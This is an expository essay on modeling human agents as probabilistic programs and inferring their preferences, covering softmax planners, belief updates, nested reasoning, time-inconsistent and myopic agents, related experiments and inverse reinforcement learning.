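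EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

where U(s, a) is the immediate payoff, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent will choose there, and E is an average over the possibilities. Expected utility appears on both sides, so the program needs two functions that call each other.

Their simplest example takes place on a line of whole numbers. The agent starts at 0 and can move one place left, stay put, or move one place right. Being at 3 is worth 1, being anywhere else is worth nothing, and the agent gets four actions. Slightly shortened, the planner looks like this:

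```
var act = function(state, timeLeft) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var action = uniformDraw([-1, 0, 1]);
    factor(100 * expectedUtility(state, action, timeLeft));
    return action;
  }});
};

var expectedUtility = function(state, action, timeLeft) {
  if (timeLeft === 1) {
    return utility(state);
  } else {
    return utility(state) + expectation(Infer({ model() {
      var next = state + action;
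      var nextAction = sample(act(next, timeLeft - 1));
      return expectedUtility(next, nextAction, timeLeft - 1);
    }}));
  }
};
```

The `act` function is Tom's chooser again, with α set to 100. To score a move, it calls `expectedUtility`, which adds the payoff of the current state to the average total of later payoffs. To compute this average, `expectedUtility` moves the agent, calls `act` to predict its next choice, and scores that choice the same way. Each call leaves one fewer action, so the process ends when time runs out.

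With four actions, the agent has just enough time to take three steps and collect its payoff at 3. Moving right at the start is worth almost exactly 1 and any other first move is worth nothing, so the agent moves right. With only three actions, it couldn't collect the payoff. Every first move would be worth nothing, and it would choose among the three moves at random.

Because the planner calls `act` to predict its later choices, it accounts for its own unreliability. If α is 1 instead of 100, the agent expects to make mistakes later, so a first step to the right is worth only about 0.27. It then takes that step 40% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

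The model of Bob's walk uses the same two functions, with a map in place of the line. He values a vegetarian restaurant at 3, a noodle shop at 2 and donuts at 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The vegetarian restaurant is seven steps away and the noodle shop five, which leaves them worth 2.3 and 1.5, so he goes to the vegetarian restaurant.

Another example shows how the planner deals with danger. Alice is hiking toward a peak worth 10 to her, and the direct route runs along the top of a steep hill, where a fall is worth -10. On a dry day she takes the direct route. Evans and his coauthors then make the path slippery, with a 10% chance at each step that she slides at right angles to her intended direction, and she now starts toward the longer route. Even a perfect planner has to allow for this randomness, because it comes from the weather. Softmax noise, which is randomness in Alice's own choices,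 matters less on this hike. Falling is so much worse than the alternatives that she rarely steps off the edge even when her choices are fairly noisy, although she may dawdle when little is at stake.

The program also computes what Alice would do in places she hopes never to reach. A policy specifies what she would do in every state and for every amount of time left, whereas a plan in the everyday sense covers only the path she expects to follow.

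### An agent that doesn't know everything

Bob and Alice know their surroundings perfectly, like the agents in the maze experiments. To relax this assumption, the book introduces partially observable problems, in which some of the state is hidden. The agent now carries a belief, meaning a probability for each state the world might be in, and revises it after every observation:

```
var updateBelief = function(belief, observation, action) {
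  return Infer({ model() {
    var before = sample(belief);
    var after = transition(before, action);
    condition(_.isEqual(observeState(after), observation));
    return after;
  }});
};
```

The first line inside the model draws a guess about the world from the agent's current belief. The next line works out what the agent's action would do if the guess were right. The `condition` line discards the guess if it would have led the agent to see something other than what it saw, and the guesses that survive become the new belief. In symbols, with b for the old belief and b′ for the new one,

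b′(s′) ∝ P(observation | s′, action) × Σ P(s′ | s, action) × b(s)

where Σ adds up the terms for every state s that the agent might have been in.

The planner keeps the same form, but when it simulates its future it includes what it might see and how its beliefs would change. The agent therefore values information without anyone adding a term for curiosity. In one of the book's examples, an agent in a foreign city knows of a restaurant of quality 3. Two others are farther away, one of quality 5 and one of quality 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Choosing between those two blindly would be worth 2.5 on average, so an agent that ignored what it could learn would go to the restaurant it knew. The optimal agent realizes that it can tell a restaurant's quality by walking up and seeing how busy it is. Each step lowers its utility by only 0.01, so it goes to look and gets a meal worth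 5, minus a small amount for the walk.

An agent's belief can also be wrong, because the program doesn't require it to match the world. The program can therefore represent Ana walking to a broken coffee machine that she thinks works.

Evans and his coauthors wrote their agents as programs, so they could reuse parts of one agent in another. One agent in the chapter on reinforcement learning knows how to get around a grid of 16 squares but not which square contains a reward. It draws one possible location from its belief, plans as if the reward were there, and revises the belief according to what it finds. They had little new code to write for this agent because they took the belief update from the chapter on hidden states and the planner from Bob's walk.

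### Running the agent in reverse

Once an agent is a function, inferring its preferences takes only a few more lines. Suppose that Tom values one of pizza and steak at 1 and the other at 0, that an observer thinks either is equally likely to be his favorite, and that α is 2. The observer then sees Tom go to the Italian restaurant:

```
Infer({ model() {
  var favorite = uniformDraw(['pizza', 'steak']);
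  var tom = makeAgent(favorite);
  observe(tom, 'italian');
  return favorite;
}});
```

The first line inside the model is the prior. The second creates a Tom with the proposed taste, and `observe` weights the run by the probability that this Tom would go to the Italian restaurant, which is 88% for a pizza lover and 12% for a steak lover. The program does the same calculation the newcomer did for Ana. The posterior for pizza is 88% after one visit and 98% after a second, independent one. If Tom had gone to the French restaurant the second time, the observer would return to even odds.

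The 98% figure is right only if the two visits were separate decisions. If Tom returned only because he had a voucher from his first visit, the second trip is almost no evidence about his taste, and the observer's estimate should stay close to 88%. The program would still give 98% unless someone had included vouchers in the model.

For a whole sequence of actions, the rule becomes

P(θ | everything observed) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, bᵢ, θ)

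where θ stands for the agent's utilities, its α and its initial belief, and Π multiplies together the probabilities of all its actions. The observer finds each belief bᵢ by running `updateBelief` on what the agent has seen so far, which means that the observer has to know what the agent saw. Evans and his coauthors later add parameters for particular biases to θ and leave the rest of the method alone.

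In slides on their work, Evans and colleagues equated this procedure, inverse reinforcement learning, with what economists call structural estimation. They suggested that psychologists and economists could use it to measure how people trade off work against leisure, and that companies could use it to recommend films or jobs.

### Agents that reason about other agents

In the inversion program, the observer reasons about Tom, and Tom reasons about restaurants, so one inference contains another. Church and WebPPL both allow this because the inference operator is an ordinary function, which a programmer can call inside another inference. The chapter *Social cognition*, from Goodman and Tenenbaum's online textbook, introduces nested inference with the example of a factory where a machine makes widgets, a tester lets only the good ones through, and an observer has to infer how strict the tester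 is from the widgets that pass.

In *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014) based a model of theory of mind on this. When Alice thinks about what Bob will do, she runs a model of Bob, and that model contains conditions of its own. If Bob is also thinking about Alice, the model of Bob contains a model of Alice, and so on. According to Chen and Chang's (2019) course slides on the paper, its examples include tic-tac-toe and a logic puzzle in which islanders must deduce their own eye color from how everyone else behaves.

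The textbook's chapter on multiple agents draws on this paper and begins with a coordination game. Alice and Bob want to meet but have lost their phones. There are two bars, and left to themselves, each would go to the more popular one with probability 55%. Here is Alice:

```
var alice = function(depth) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var mine = chooseBar();
    var his = sample(bob(depth - 1));
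    condition(mine === his);
    return mine;
  }});
};
```

Alice imagines choosing a bar in her usual way, imagines where Bob would go, and keeps only the cases in which they meet. Bob's function does the same with Alice, and `depth` counts down so that the reasoning stops at a Bob who follows his own preference without considering Alice.

At depth 1, Alice thinks about that simple Bob and picks the popular bar with probability 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), or 60%. At depth 2, she considers a Bob who has considered her, and the probability rises to 69%. It is 88% at depth 5 and 98% at depth 10. A slight preference becomes near agreement, although neither of them has learned anything new about the bars or each other.

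This result is calculated from assumptions and doesn't show whether people reason this way. If Alice stopped at a depth of 1 and Bob went where he liked, they would meet only 51% of the time. Alice could do better by always going to the popular bar if she thinks Bob is even slightly more likely to be there, but at a depth of 1 the program has her choose the other bar 40% of the time.

The game specifies only what Alice hopes will happen, with no utilities and no α. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) argue that agents in general need neither rewards nor exponential weights. They describe an agent's preferences directly as probabilities and derive rewards from those, reversing the usual order. Their approach challenges the `factor` line at the center of most of the book's agents, because the main argument for that line is convenience.

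Nested inference can also model conversation. In the book's last example, someone has planted three seeds, and a speaker remarks that some of them have sprouted. The remark is literally true whether one, two or all three have sprouted, and a literal listener gives each case a probability of a third. A more thoughtful listener reasons that a speaker who had seen three sprouts would probably have said "all." With α = 2, such a speaker says "some" only 10% of the time, and the listener's probability that all three have sprouted falls to about 5%. Most people interpret "some" in much the same way, and the model produces this effect without a special rule for the word, because the speaker and listener reason about each other.

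### Why exact answers become expensive

The planner on the number line has three possible actions at each step, so looking ten steps ahead means considering 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. Most of that work is repetition, because the agent can be in only 21 places after ten steps and many sequences lead to the same one. If the program stores each result the first time and looks it up afterward, a technique called memoization, the amount of computation grows much more slowly with the number of steps. In WebPPL this requires only wrapping each function in `dp.cache`. Stuhlmüller and Goodman used a related idea for nested reasoning, translating a program into a system of equations and solving those. Chen and Chang say that the computation this method needs grows in proportion to the depth of nesting, while the computation for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a common method based on random sampling, grows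 exponentially.

Storing results helps less when the agent is uncertain. Two agents in the same place may have different beliefs because they saw different things on the way, so they need separate calculations. Evans and his coauthors point out that many such problems can be described in a few sentences but can't be solved exactly in practice. This is one reason the book's worlds have a few dozen squares at most.

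The usual remedy is to estimate answers by sampling, which causes its own problems when one inference is inside another. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* reports that the approaches in existing systems led to inconsistent estimates, which may not converge to the right answer however long the program runs. Softmax choice shows how this can happen. Suppose that α is 1 and an action's true expected utility is 0, but a rough estimate comes out as 1 half the time and −1 the other half. The errors average to zero, but after exponentiation the average weight is about 1.54 instead of 1, so the program favors actions whose utility it has estimated poorly. The paper gives conditions under which nested estimates do converge, but a programmer has to know about them.

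### Who used the book

There is little evidence that people used Evans and Stuhlmüller's book, and much of it comes from the authors' own circle. On a page titled *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT recommends the book as an additional resource for the textbook of that name. In that textbook, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2016) thank Stuhlmüller for technical help and list the same center among their funders. The textbook's software also requires *webppl-agents*, the library of ready-made planners, grids and other small environments that accompanies Evans and Stuhlmüller's book.

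Farther from MIT and Stanford, *Resources*, a reading list for a University of Waterloo course in early 2021, includes the book under applications, though this doesn't show that any students read it. *Sequential Decision Making*, a tutorial for a probabilistic programming tool called FlipPy, is better evidence that someone studied the method closely, because its planning code is inspired by the chapter on Bob's walk and rebuilds the method in another system. The AI safety volunteers at StampyAI also include the chapters in their dataset of alignment research, alongside blog posts and papers.

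Both books also had few stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users can star projects they like. The book's repository had 65 by about 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *probabilistic-programs*, and Goodman and Tenenbaum's textbook had 290, according to Ecosyste.ms' *probmods / probmods2*. Stars are only a rough measure of interest, because a person can read a whole book online without leaving one.

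WebPPL made the book's examples easy to run, but it probably limited the book's reach, because most machine learning researchers worked in Python and would have had to translate anything they wanted to use. The latest release of WebPPL dates from April 2019, as GitPedia's *Webppl* records, and its developers no longer actively maintain it. According to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*, the maintainers of the book's site have kept it on a version from that year so that the examples still work.

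## Inferring preferences from people who are biased or misinformed

Softmax choice models every mistake as a random slip. That suits a badly thrown ball, but not a person who smokes every day while trying to quit. Suppose an observer considers only two possibilities, that this person values a cigarette at 1 more than going without or at 1 less, and that α is 1. Each day's cigarette then multiplies the odds that the person wants to smoke by about 2.7, and after ten days the observer puts those odds at 22,000 to 1.

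In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in February 2016, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modeled people as making predictable errors as well as random ones. Their program infers a person's errors and preferences together. They warn that a model can predict a smoker's behavior well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. A companion paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), extended the approach to people who plan only roughly or only a short way ahead.

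### False beliefs

Some apparent mistakes make sense once the observer knows what the person believed. Suppose a woman who loves noodles walks to a noodle shop, finds it closed, and goes to a vegetarian café instead. An observer who assumes she knew the shop was closed will take the whole walk as evidence that she likes vegetarian food.

To represent her, the planner averages over the states of the world that she considers possible, whether or not they include the real one:

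EU(b, a) = E[U(s, a) + EU(b′, a′)], with s drawn from b

Here, b is her current belief, and b′ is her belief after she acts and sees the result. If b assigns a high probability to the shop being open, she counts the noodles at nearly their full value when she plans, although she will never get them.

The observer has to infer b along with her tastes, and the two inferences depend on each other. If she thought the shop was open, her route is most plausible if she likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, she would have walked the same way however she felt about noodles, so the observer learns nothing about that preference.

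False beliefs can't explain every bad choice. The textbook by Evans and his coauthors describes Fred, a smoker who knows the health risks, has tried to quit several times and still wants to quit. His cravings change what he wants but give him no new information about the world. In these models a belief changes only in response to an observation, so Fred can't be modeled as someone who briefly believes smoking is wonderful and changes his mind after each cigarette.

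### Preferences that reverse

Fred wants one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Psychologists and economists call this time inconsistency. A common model of it is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a larger k means a more impatient person. With k = 1, a reward of 4 at time 3 and a reward of 7 at time 5 compare as follows.

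| Reward | Value at time 0 | Value at time 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 at time 3 | 4/(1 + 3) = 1.00 | 4/(1 + 0) = 4.00 |
| 7 at time 5 | 7/(1 + 5) = 1.17 | 7/(1 + 2) = 2.33 |

At time 0, the person prefers to wait for the larger reward. By time 3, the smaller one is available immediately and is worth nearly twice as much to her. The rewards haven't changed, and she has learned nothing new.

Impatience alone doesn't cause this. An exponential discounter multiplies a reward by the same factor, say 0.8, for every step of delay. To them, the larger reward is worth 12% more than the smaller one at both time 0 and time 3, because the rewards are two steps apart either way. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 discounts near steps more steeply than distant ones. Moving a reward from now to one step away halves its value, but moving it from ten steps away to eleven reduces its value by only 8%. Evans and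 colleagues give the example of someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30.

### Two walks to a café

What a person does depends on what she expects to do later as well as on her discount curve. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two women, Alice and Beth, who walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes one of the donut branches, and she stops there and eats a donut. This is a poor plan whatever she likes best. If she wanted a donut, the other branch was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she could have kept walking.

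The planning equation now needs a delay d, which is how far in the future the walker imagines an action:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

When she actually chooses, d is 0. The important question is how she predicts a′, her own next choice. A naive agent assumes that her later self will weigh things as she does now, so she predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated agent knows that each later moment will feel like the present when it arrives, so she predicts a′ using a delay of 0. In the program, the difference is one argument:

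```
var nextAction = sample(act(next, delay + 1));  // naive
var nextAction = sample(act(next, 0));          // sophisticated
```

The numbers in the table fit Alice's walk if she reaches the donut shop after 3 minutes and the café after 5, and values the donut at 4 and the café at 7. Before she sets off, the café is worth 1.17 to her and the donut 1.00. She expects to make the same comparison at the door of the donut shop, so she sees no risk in walking past. But at the door, the donut is worth 4.00 to her and the café 2.33.

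Beth has the same tastes and the same impatience, but she is sophisticated, so she predicts that the direct route will end with a donut, which is worth only 1.00 to her at the start. A detour that gets her to the café after 5.5 minutes is worth 7/6.5, or 1.08, so she takes it. If the detour took 7 minutes, it would be worth only 0.88, and she would do better to go for the donut. Evans and colleagues say that without a detour, Beth would either go straight to the nearer donut branch or, if she liked the café enough, correctly predict that she would resist. With these numbers, she would resist if the café were worth more than 12 to her.

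Beth ends up at the café because she made sure she would never stand at that door, not because her foresight makes her less impatient. Alice's naivety is a kind of false belief, about herself instead of the streets. If someone convinced her that she would give in, she would plan as Beth does.

Evans and colleagues also gave each restaurant two payoffs, one on arrival and one a step later. A meal with a large immediate payoff and a small or negative later one, as donuts might have for many people, is tempting only at close range.

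### Planning a short way ahead

A simple computer program could easily avoid hyperbolic discounting, but other errors come from limits that any planner has. Looking at every possible future takes too long, so people use shortcuts. According to Kumar's progress report, the 2015 paper added some of these shortcuts to the same framework. It included agents who estimate a plan's value by running random simulations of it (Monte Carlo planning) and two kinds of "greedy" or "myopic" agents.

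The textbook gives formal versions of short-sighted planning. A reward-myopic agent acts as if the world will end after C steps. Its equation simply stops early:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)] if d + 1 < C, and U(s, a) otherwise

After each step, the agent plans again with the same short horizon. This saves a lot of computation and often works. It fails on a mountain where the climb gets more exhausting all the way to the summit, because the agent sees only the climb and never sets out.

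An update-myopic agent counts all future rewards but assumes that it will stop learning after C steps. While it imagines the next C steps, it revises its belief by the usual rule. Beyond that point, it drops the part of the rule that uses observations:

b′(s′) ∝ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The update-myopic agent still tracks where its movements would take it, but it expects to learn nothing on the way. The optimal visitor to a foreign city walked to two distant restaurants to find out which was good. An update-myopic visitor with a small C assumes she couldn't tell which was good even at the door, so she settles for the restaurant she knows or tries one nearby.

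The textbook cites evidence that update-myopic planning fits people's behavior well in a standard laboratory task, in which they choose repeatedly between options with unknown chances of giving a reward. That evidence is limited to a task where one try is enough to learn something about any option, whereas finding a restaurant can take several steps that reveal nothing.

A reward-myopic agent can look a lot like Alice, since both favor nearby rewards and mispredict their later choices. But a hyperbolic discounter gives even distant rewards some weight, while a reward-myopic agent gives full weight to rewards within its horizon and none to those beyond it.

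### What the observer concludes

In the 2016 paper, a complete description of a walker is

θ = (b, U, Y, k, α)

where b is her initial belief, U her utilities, k her impatience and α her consistency. Y is her type, which says whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated. The observer applies Bayes' rule to all of these together. Evans and colleagues gave each quantity a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid of values, and had WebPPL compute the probability of every combination.

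A version with only four combinations shows why the type matters. The observer has seen Alice's walk, and the likelihoods below are invented for the example.

| Walker | Probability of Alice's walk | Posterior, unbiased walkers only | Posterior, both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, prefers donuts | 0.10 | 83% | 12% |
| Unbiased, prefers vegetarian food | 0.02 | 17% | 2% |
| Naive, prefers donuts | 0.10 | not considered | 12% |
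| Naive, prefers vegetarian food | 0.60 | not considered | 73% |

Donut lovers get a low likelihood because most of them would have gone to the nearer branch. An unbiased walker who prefers vegetarian food is even less likely to take this route, because she would have to make a large slip at the wrong moment. Two observers who see the same walk, start with equal priors and apply Bayes' rule correctly can therefore reach opposite conclusions. One who allows only for unbiased walkers gives donuts a probability of 0.10/0.12, or 83%, while one who allows for both types gives vegetarian food 0.62/0.82, or 76%.

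The second answer depends on how common the observer thinks naive walkers are. If the prior probability of naivety is 10% instead of 50%, Alice is slightly more likely to prefer donuts, with a probability of 56%. The observer infers that she prefers the café only if the prior is above about 14%, so the inference doesn't require believing that most people give in to temptation.

Her walk also shows roughly how strong her preference is. If k is 1 and a donut is worth 4, a naive walker sets out for the café only if it is worth more than 6 to her, and gives in on the way only if the café is worth less than 12. In the full model in Evans and colleagues' paper, too, a naive walker must value the café more than the donut, but not too much more. Assuming she knows the area, the only other plausible explanation under that model is that her choices are very noisy.

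The two conclusions lead to different advice. An app that infers that Alice loves donuts will send her coupons for them, which she would not have wanted before she set off. One that infers that she prefers the café could suggest Beth's detour. In slides on the 2016 paper, Evans and colleagues listed helping people overcome their biases as one of the aims of the work.

### Donuts twice, and a job left until the last day

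Evans and colleagues ran a harder simulation in which the observer sees three walks by the same person. Two end at the donut shop, and one takes Beth's detour to the café. The full model gave a probability of 0.59, plus or minus 0.05, that the person prefers the café, although counting visits would favor donuts. That probability rose when they made very noisy choices less likely in the prior. A model with no time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise, which also made its predictions of the person's next choice vague.

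The detour matters so much because a donut lover has no reason to make it. The two donut visits are fairly weak evidence, since a person who prefers the café may give in to temptation on some days. The simulation shows that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one, but 0.59 is close to even odds, and three walks leave plenty of doubt about which place this person prefers.

Procrastination leads to larger errors. Suppose a chore gives Ana a utility of −1 on the day she does it and 2.2 the day after, and that she is naive with k = 1. Doing it today is worth −1 + 2.2/2, or 0.10. Doing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.2/3, or 0.23, so she puts it off, sincerely intending to do it tomorrow. The next day the figures are the same, and she puts it off again. She does it on the last possible day, when the alternative is to get nothing. If there were even a tiny penalty for waiting, someone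 with no discounting would have done the chore on the first day.

The textbook compares two observers who watch a person do this with a ten-day time limit and a small penalty for waiting. The first assumes that the person doesn't discount, while the second also considers naive discounting. With two days left, the first observer is almost certain that the person doesn't care enough to do the work, and puts the probability of a last-minute effort at 0.005. The second puts it at about 0.2, and no higher because the person may not care or may be too impatient to do the work even at the last minute.

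When the person does the work, the observer that ruled out discounting must conclude that the person cares a great deal about the reward but chooses almost at random, because nothing else in its model explains why someone would pass up a good option day after day. The observer that allowed for discounting raises its estimate of the reward and barely changes its estimate of how randomly the person chooses.

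Kumar says that the 2015 paper also included a procrastination scenario and showed that an observer who assumes optimal planning makes mistakes that "can get arbitrarily bad." The textbook's example suggests one way this can happen. Such an observer treats each day of waiting as further evidence that the person doesn't care. A naive procrastinator with a month to spare could wait the whole month, and the observer would grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

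Short-sighted planning misleads an observer in a different way. In another of the textbook's examples, a person chooses repeatedly between chocolate and an unknown option that gives the same result every time, either champagne, worth 20 to her, or nothing. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it gives nothing, and she takes the chocolate. If she plans perfectly and has ten choices ahead of her, she would refuse to try the unknown option only if chocolate were worth more than about 16 to her, because trying it once could improve all her later choices. If she thinks only about the current choice, she refuses whenever chocolate is worth more than 6, which is 30% of 20. An observer who assumes perfect planning therefore infers a stronger love of chocolate the more choices she has left, while one who allows for short-sightedness can explain her behavior without inferring this.

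### Asking people to explain the walks

In all of these simulations, Evans and colleagues assumed that the richer model gives better answers. They tested this assumption in three experiments by showing the same kinds of walks to people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

The first experiment had 120 participants in two groups, one of which saw Alice's walk and the other Beth's. Both groups had already seen two walks in which the person took an efficient route to the café, and they knew that the person was well informed about the area. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. The group that saw Alice's walk rated giving in to temptation as most plausible, while the group that saw Beth's chose avoiding temptation. The other explanations included wanting variety and enjoying a long walk.

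This result is less impressive than it looks, because the setup had already ruled out false beliefs and suggested that the person liked the café. However, Evans and colleagues took the four explanations from a pilot study, using the ones participants gave most often when they explained the walks in their own words.

The second experiment took away the help. There were no earlier walks, and the person might be misinformed. In Beth's case, the noodle shop on her route was now closed. The 31 participants who saw Alice's walk and the 40 who saw Beth's wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted according to four properties in the model:

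| Property | How the model represents it |
|---|---|
| Doesn't know that the nearer donut branch is open | Gives it a probability below 0.15 of being open |
| Wrongly thinks the noodle shop is open | Gives it a probability above 0.85 of being open |
| Likes the farther donut branch more | Gives it a higher utility than the nearer branch |
| Is time-inconsistent | Is naive or sophisticated |

Few explanations fell outside these categories. One participant suggested that the walker had headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. Evans and colleagues compared how often people mentioned each property with how probable that property made the walk in the model. For both walks, people and the model agreed on the top three of the four properties, which only means they agreed on which one came last.

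More interestingly, both people and the model favored false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation (time inconsistency) as explanations. The model does so because temptation produces these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as they did for Alice, whereas a false belief can produce them with many different utilities. People may have had simpler reasons, since not knowing about a shop is very common and is a short explanation.

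In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three walks from the simulation and said whether the person preferred the café or the donut shop. The café was chosen by 54%, which is close to the model's 0.59. But 54% is 27 people, and random guessing would produce at least that many about a third of the time. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 percentage points, which is wide enough to include an even split. With 50 people choosing between two options, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points.

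The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the model's 0.59 is a degree of confidence and 54% is a share of people. If every participant had been 59% confident in the café and had given the likelier answer, all 50 would have chosen it. The experiment does provide some evidence against the simpler theory that people judge preferences by counting visits. Under that theory, a clear majority should have chosen donuts, but fewer than half did.

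### When everyone agrees and may still be wrong

Together, the experiments show fairly convincingly that people explain behavior in terms of temptation and ignorance without being prompted, but not that these explanations are correct. Alice and Beth are dots on a grid, so they have no real preferences to infer. Even if they were real people, observers could agree with one another and with the model and still be wrong.

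Participants may have reached the model's conclusions partly because of the choice of restaurants. People associate a donut shop and a vegetarian café with a familiar story about willpower, and the experiments didn't repeat the walks with, say, two bookshops. The model had no such associations, because it gave every utility in its range the same prior probability.

According to Kumar, Evans and his colleagues treated human judgment as a "gold standard" only for simple everyday situations, and did so because algorithms for learning preferences were still so primitive. This was a sensible start, since a program that can't match an observer's guesses about simple preferences is unlikely to do better on harder cases. But they had promised in their grant proposal to test the algorithms on real-world data and compare the results with people's judgments about their own preferences, and the 2016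 paper includes neither. It ends by listing more realistic domains and standards other than human judgment as the next priorities.

A better test would use people who can say what they want. If someone orders a salad for next week but buys a donut today, and pays to have the donut shop removed from a delivery app, that is much stronger evidence of temptation than any single walk could be. The textbook mentions smokers who buy patches and throw away their cigarettes, which costs money and makes little sense for someone who is happy to smoke.

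Even then, someone has to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes counts. The model treats Alice's undiscounted preference as her real one, so it ranks the café above the donut shop, 7 to 4. This favors what she wants at the start of her walk over what she wants at the door of the donut shop, before the observer has seen anything. Most people would probably agree with that choice in the case of smoking, but it's less obviously right for someone who plans a weekend of work and spends it with friends. More observations of behavior can't resolve this, and in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that they can't reveal the reward of any agent whose degree of rationality is unknown.

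### People who plan in routines

Daniel Filan, who had worked on the textbook, soon helped extend the approach to another common habit, planning in large chunks, in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018). For example, someone crossing a city chooses between walking and taking a taxi, without considering every path her body could follow. She may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. An observer who assumes she considered every option could conclude that she enjoys sitting in taxis.

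Cundy and Filan call these chunks options, a term from reinforcement learning. An option is a routine that a person can start in certain situations and then follows until it ends. A single action counts as a very short option. The person chooses among options by softmax, and an option's value is the total reward she can expect if she starts it and keeps choosing in the same noisy way afterward.

The observer sees her actions but not where one option ends and the next begins. A four-step drive to a landmark might be four separate decisions, or one use of a routine for getting there, or a few separate steps followed by the routine. That makes five possibilities in all, and the observer has to add up their probabilities:

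P(actions | reward) = Σ P(actions | options) × P(options | reward)

Cundy and Filan name a 2016 model by Ryo Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum as the work most closely related to theirs. In that model, tasks themselves consist of goals and subgoals. Cundy and Filan instead assume that people impose routines on a task to make planning easier.

They tested this in a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The driver picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and earns a reward of 20 for delivering the passenger to the right one. Each move reduces the reward by 1, except that entering up to five of the squares carries no penalty, perhaps because they have little traffic or the driver likes them. The observer has to work out which squares these are, choosing among about 6.7 million possible reward functions. The driver has routines that are useful but not quite optimal. For example, she might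 reach one landmark by first driving to her workplace on the square next to it.

An observer that ignored the routines did worse as it saw more trips, assigning the true reward a lower and lower probability. Cundy and Filan then made the task harder by not telling their own observer which routines the driver had. They specified only that there were up to three, each leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. After five trips, their observer assigned the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the observer that ignored routines. The simulation favored their method, since they generated the driver's trips from the same kind of model that their observer used. But it shows how badly standard inference can fail when a competent driver has a few habits.

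Cundy and Filan also tested their model on real people, using records of thousands of games of Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking on links. Given a player's clicks so far, the model had to choose between the player's target and a random article equally far from the current page, so guessing would be right half the time. The model was right 62% of the time on average without routines, and 66% with routines for reaching frequently visited articles, such as *United States* and *Europe*. It fit the games best when it had routines for about 150 such articles, which the researchers thought was a reasonable number of topics for a player to know well.

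The improvement is modest, and an earlier method with features designed by hand for this game did better. That method relied heavily on the text of the articles, though, while Cundy and Filan's model used only the links. Unlike the walks to the café, Wikispeedia has a record of each player's target, so a prediction can be marked right or wrong. Predicting a target is still easier than inferring values, because the game assigned the targets and the players didn't need any other reason to want them.

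Cundy and Filan had to choose the routines for Wikispeedia themselves, and they used the articles that appeared most often in the training games. Their method for inferring unknown routines worked on the taxi's small grid but couldn't have handled 150 articles, because the number of ways to divide up a person's actions grows exponentially. They considered discarding unlikely divisions early, but this would be safe only if they already had a very good model of how people behave. With a poor model, they might discard the division that matched what the person actually did.

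## Explicit models of human reasoning compared with what machine learning offered

The case for bringing cognitive science into AI safety rests on four premises:

1. People depart systematically from their own preferences.
2. An observer who treats these departures as random noise can reach the wrong conclusion even with unlimited data.
3. Cognitive science describes the departures.
4. Its descriptions are accurate enough to correct for them.

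Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and a simple calculation supports the second. Suppose a man would rather have a salad for lunch, but gives in at the counter and takes a donut on 70% of days. An observer who assumes softmax choice with α = 1 will conclude that he values the donut more, by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. After ten lunches, this estimate is very rough. After 10,000, it is precise to within about 0.04 but still wrong about which food he prefers. The observer can't detect the error from the data, because the model accurately predicts how often he takes the donut. This is model misspecification, in which none of the hypotheses considered matches the process that produced the data.

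The third premise is partly true. Evans and Stuhlmüller took their models of temptation and short-sighted planning from psychology and economics, but their programs covered only a few of the hundreds of biases that researchers in those fields have documented. Most of the argument has been about the fourth premise.

### The people in machine learning's models

Machine learning researchers had their own models of people, which were simpler but could handle far more data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used one to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh:

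P(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route)

The reward is a weighted sum of 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. To find the weights, the program starts with a guess and calculates how many miles of each kind of road a driver with those weights would cover on average. It then adjusts the weights until the results match the taxis' actual totals. Many probability distributions over routes would match the totals, so the program uses the one with maximum entropy, which favors no route more than the totals require.

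The formula of Ziebart and colleagues applies softmax choice to whole routes instead of single actions, and the two methods can give different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the airport, and two of them share their first street. A driver who makes a softmax choice at each corner takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Their formula gives each route a probability of one third.

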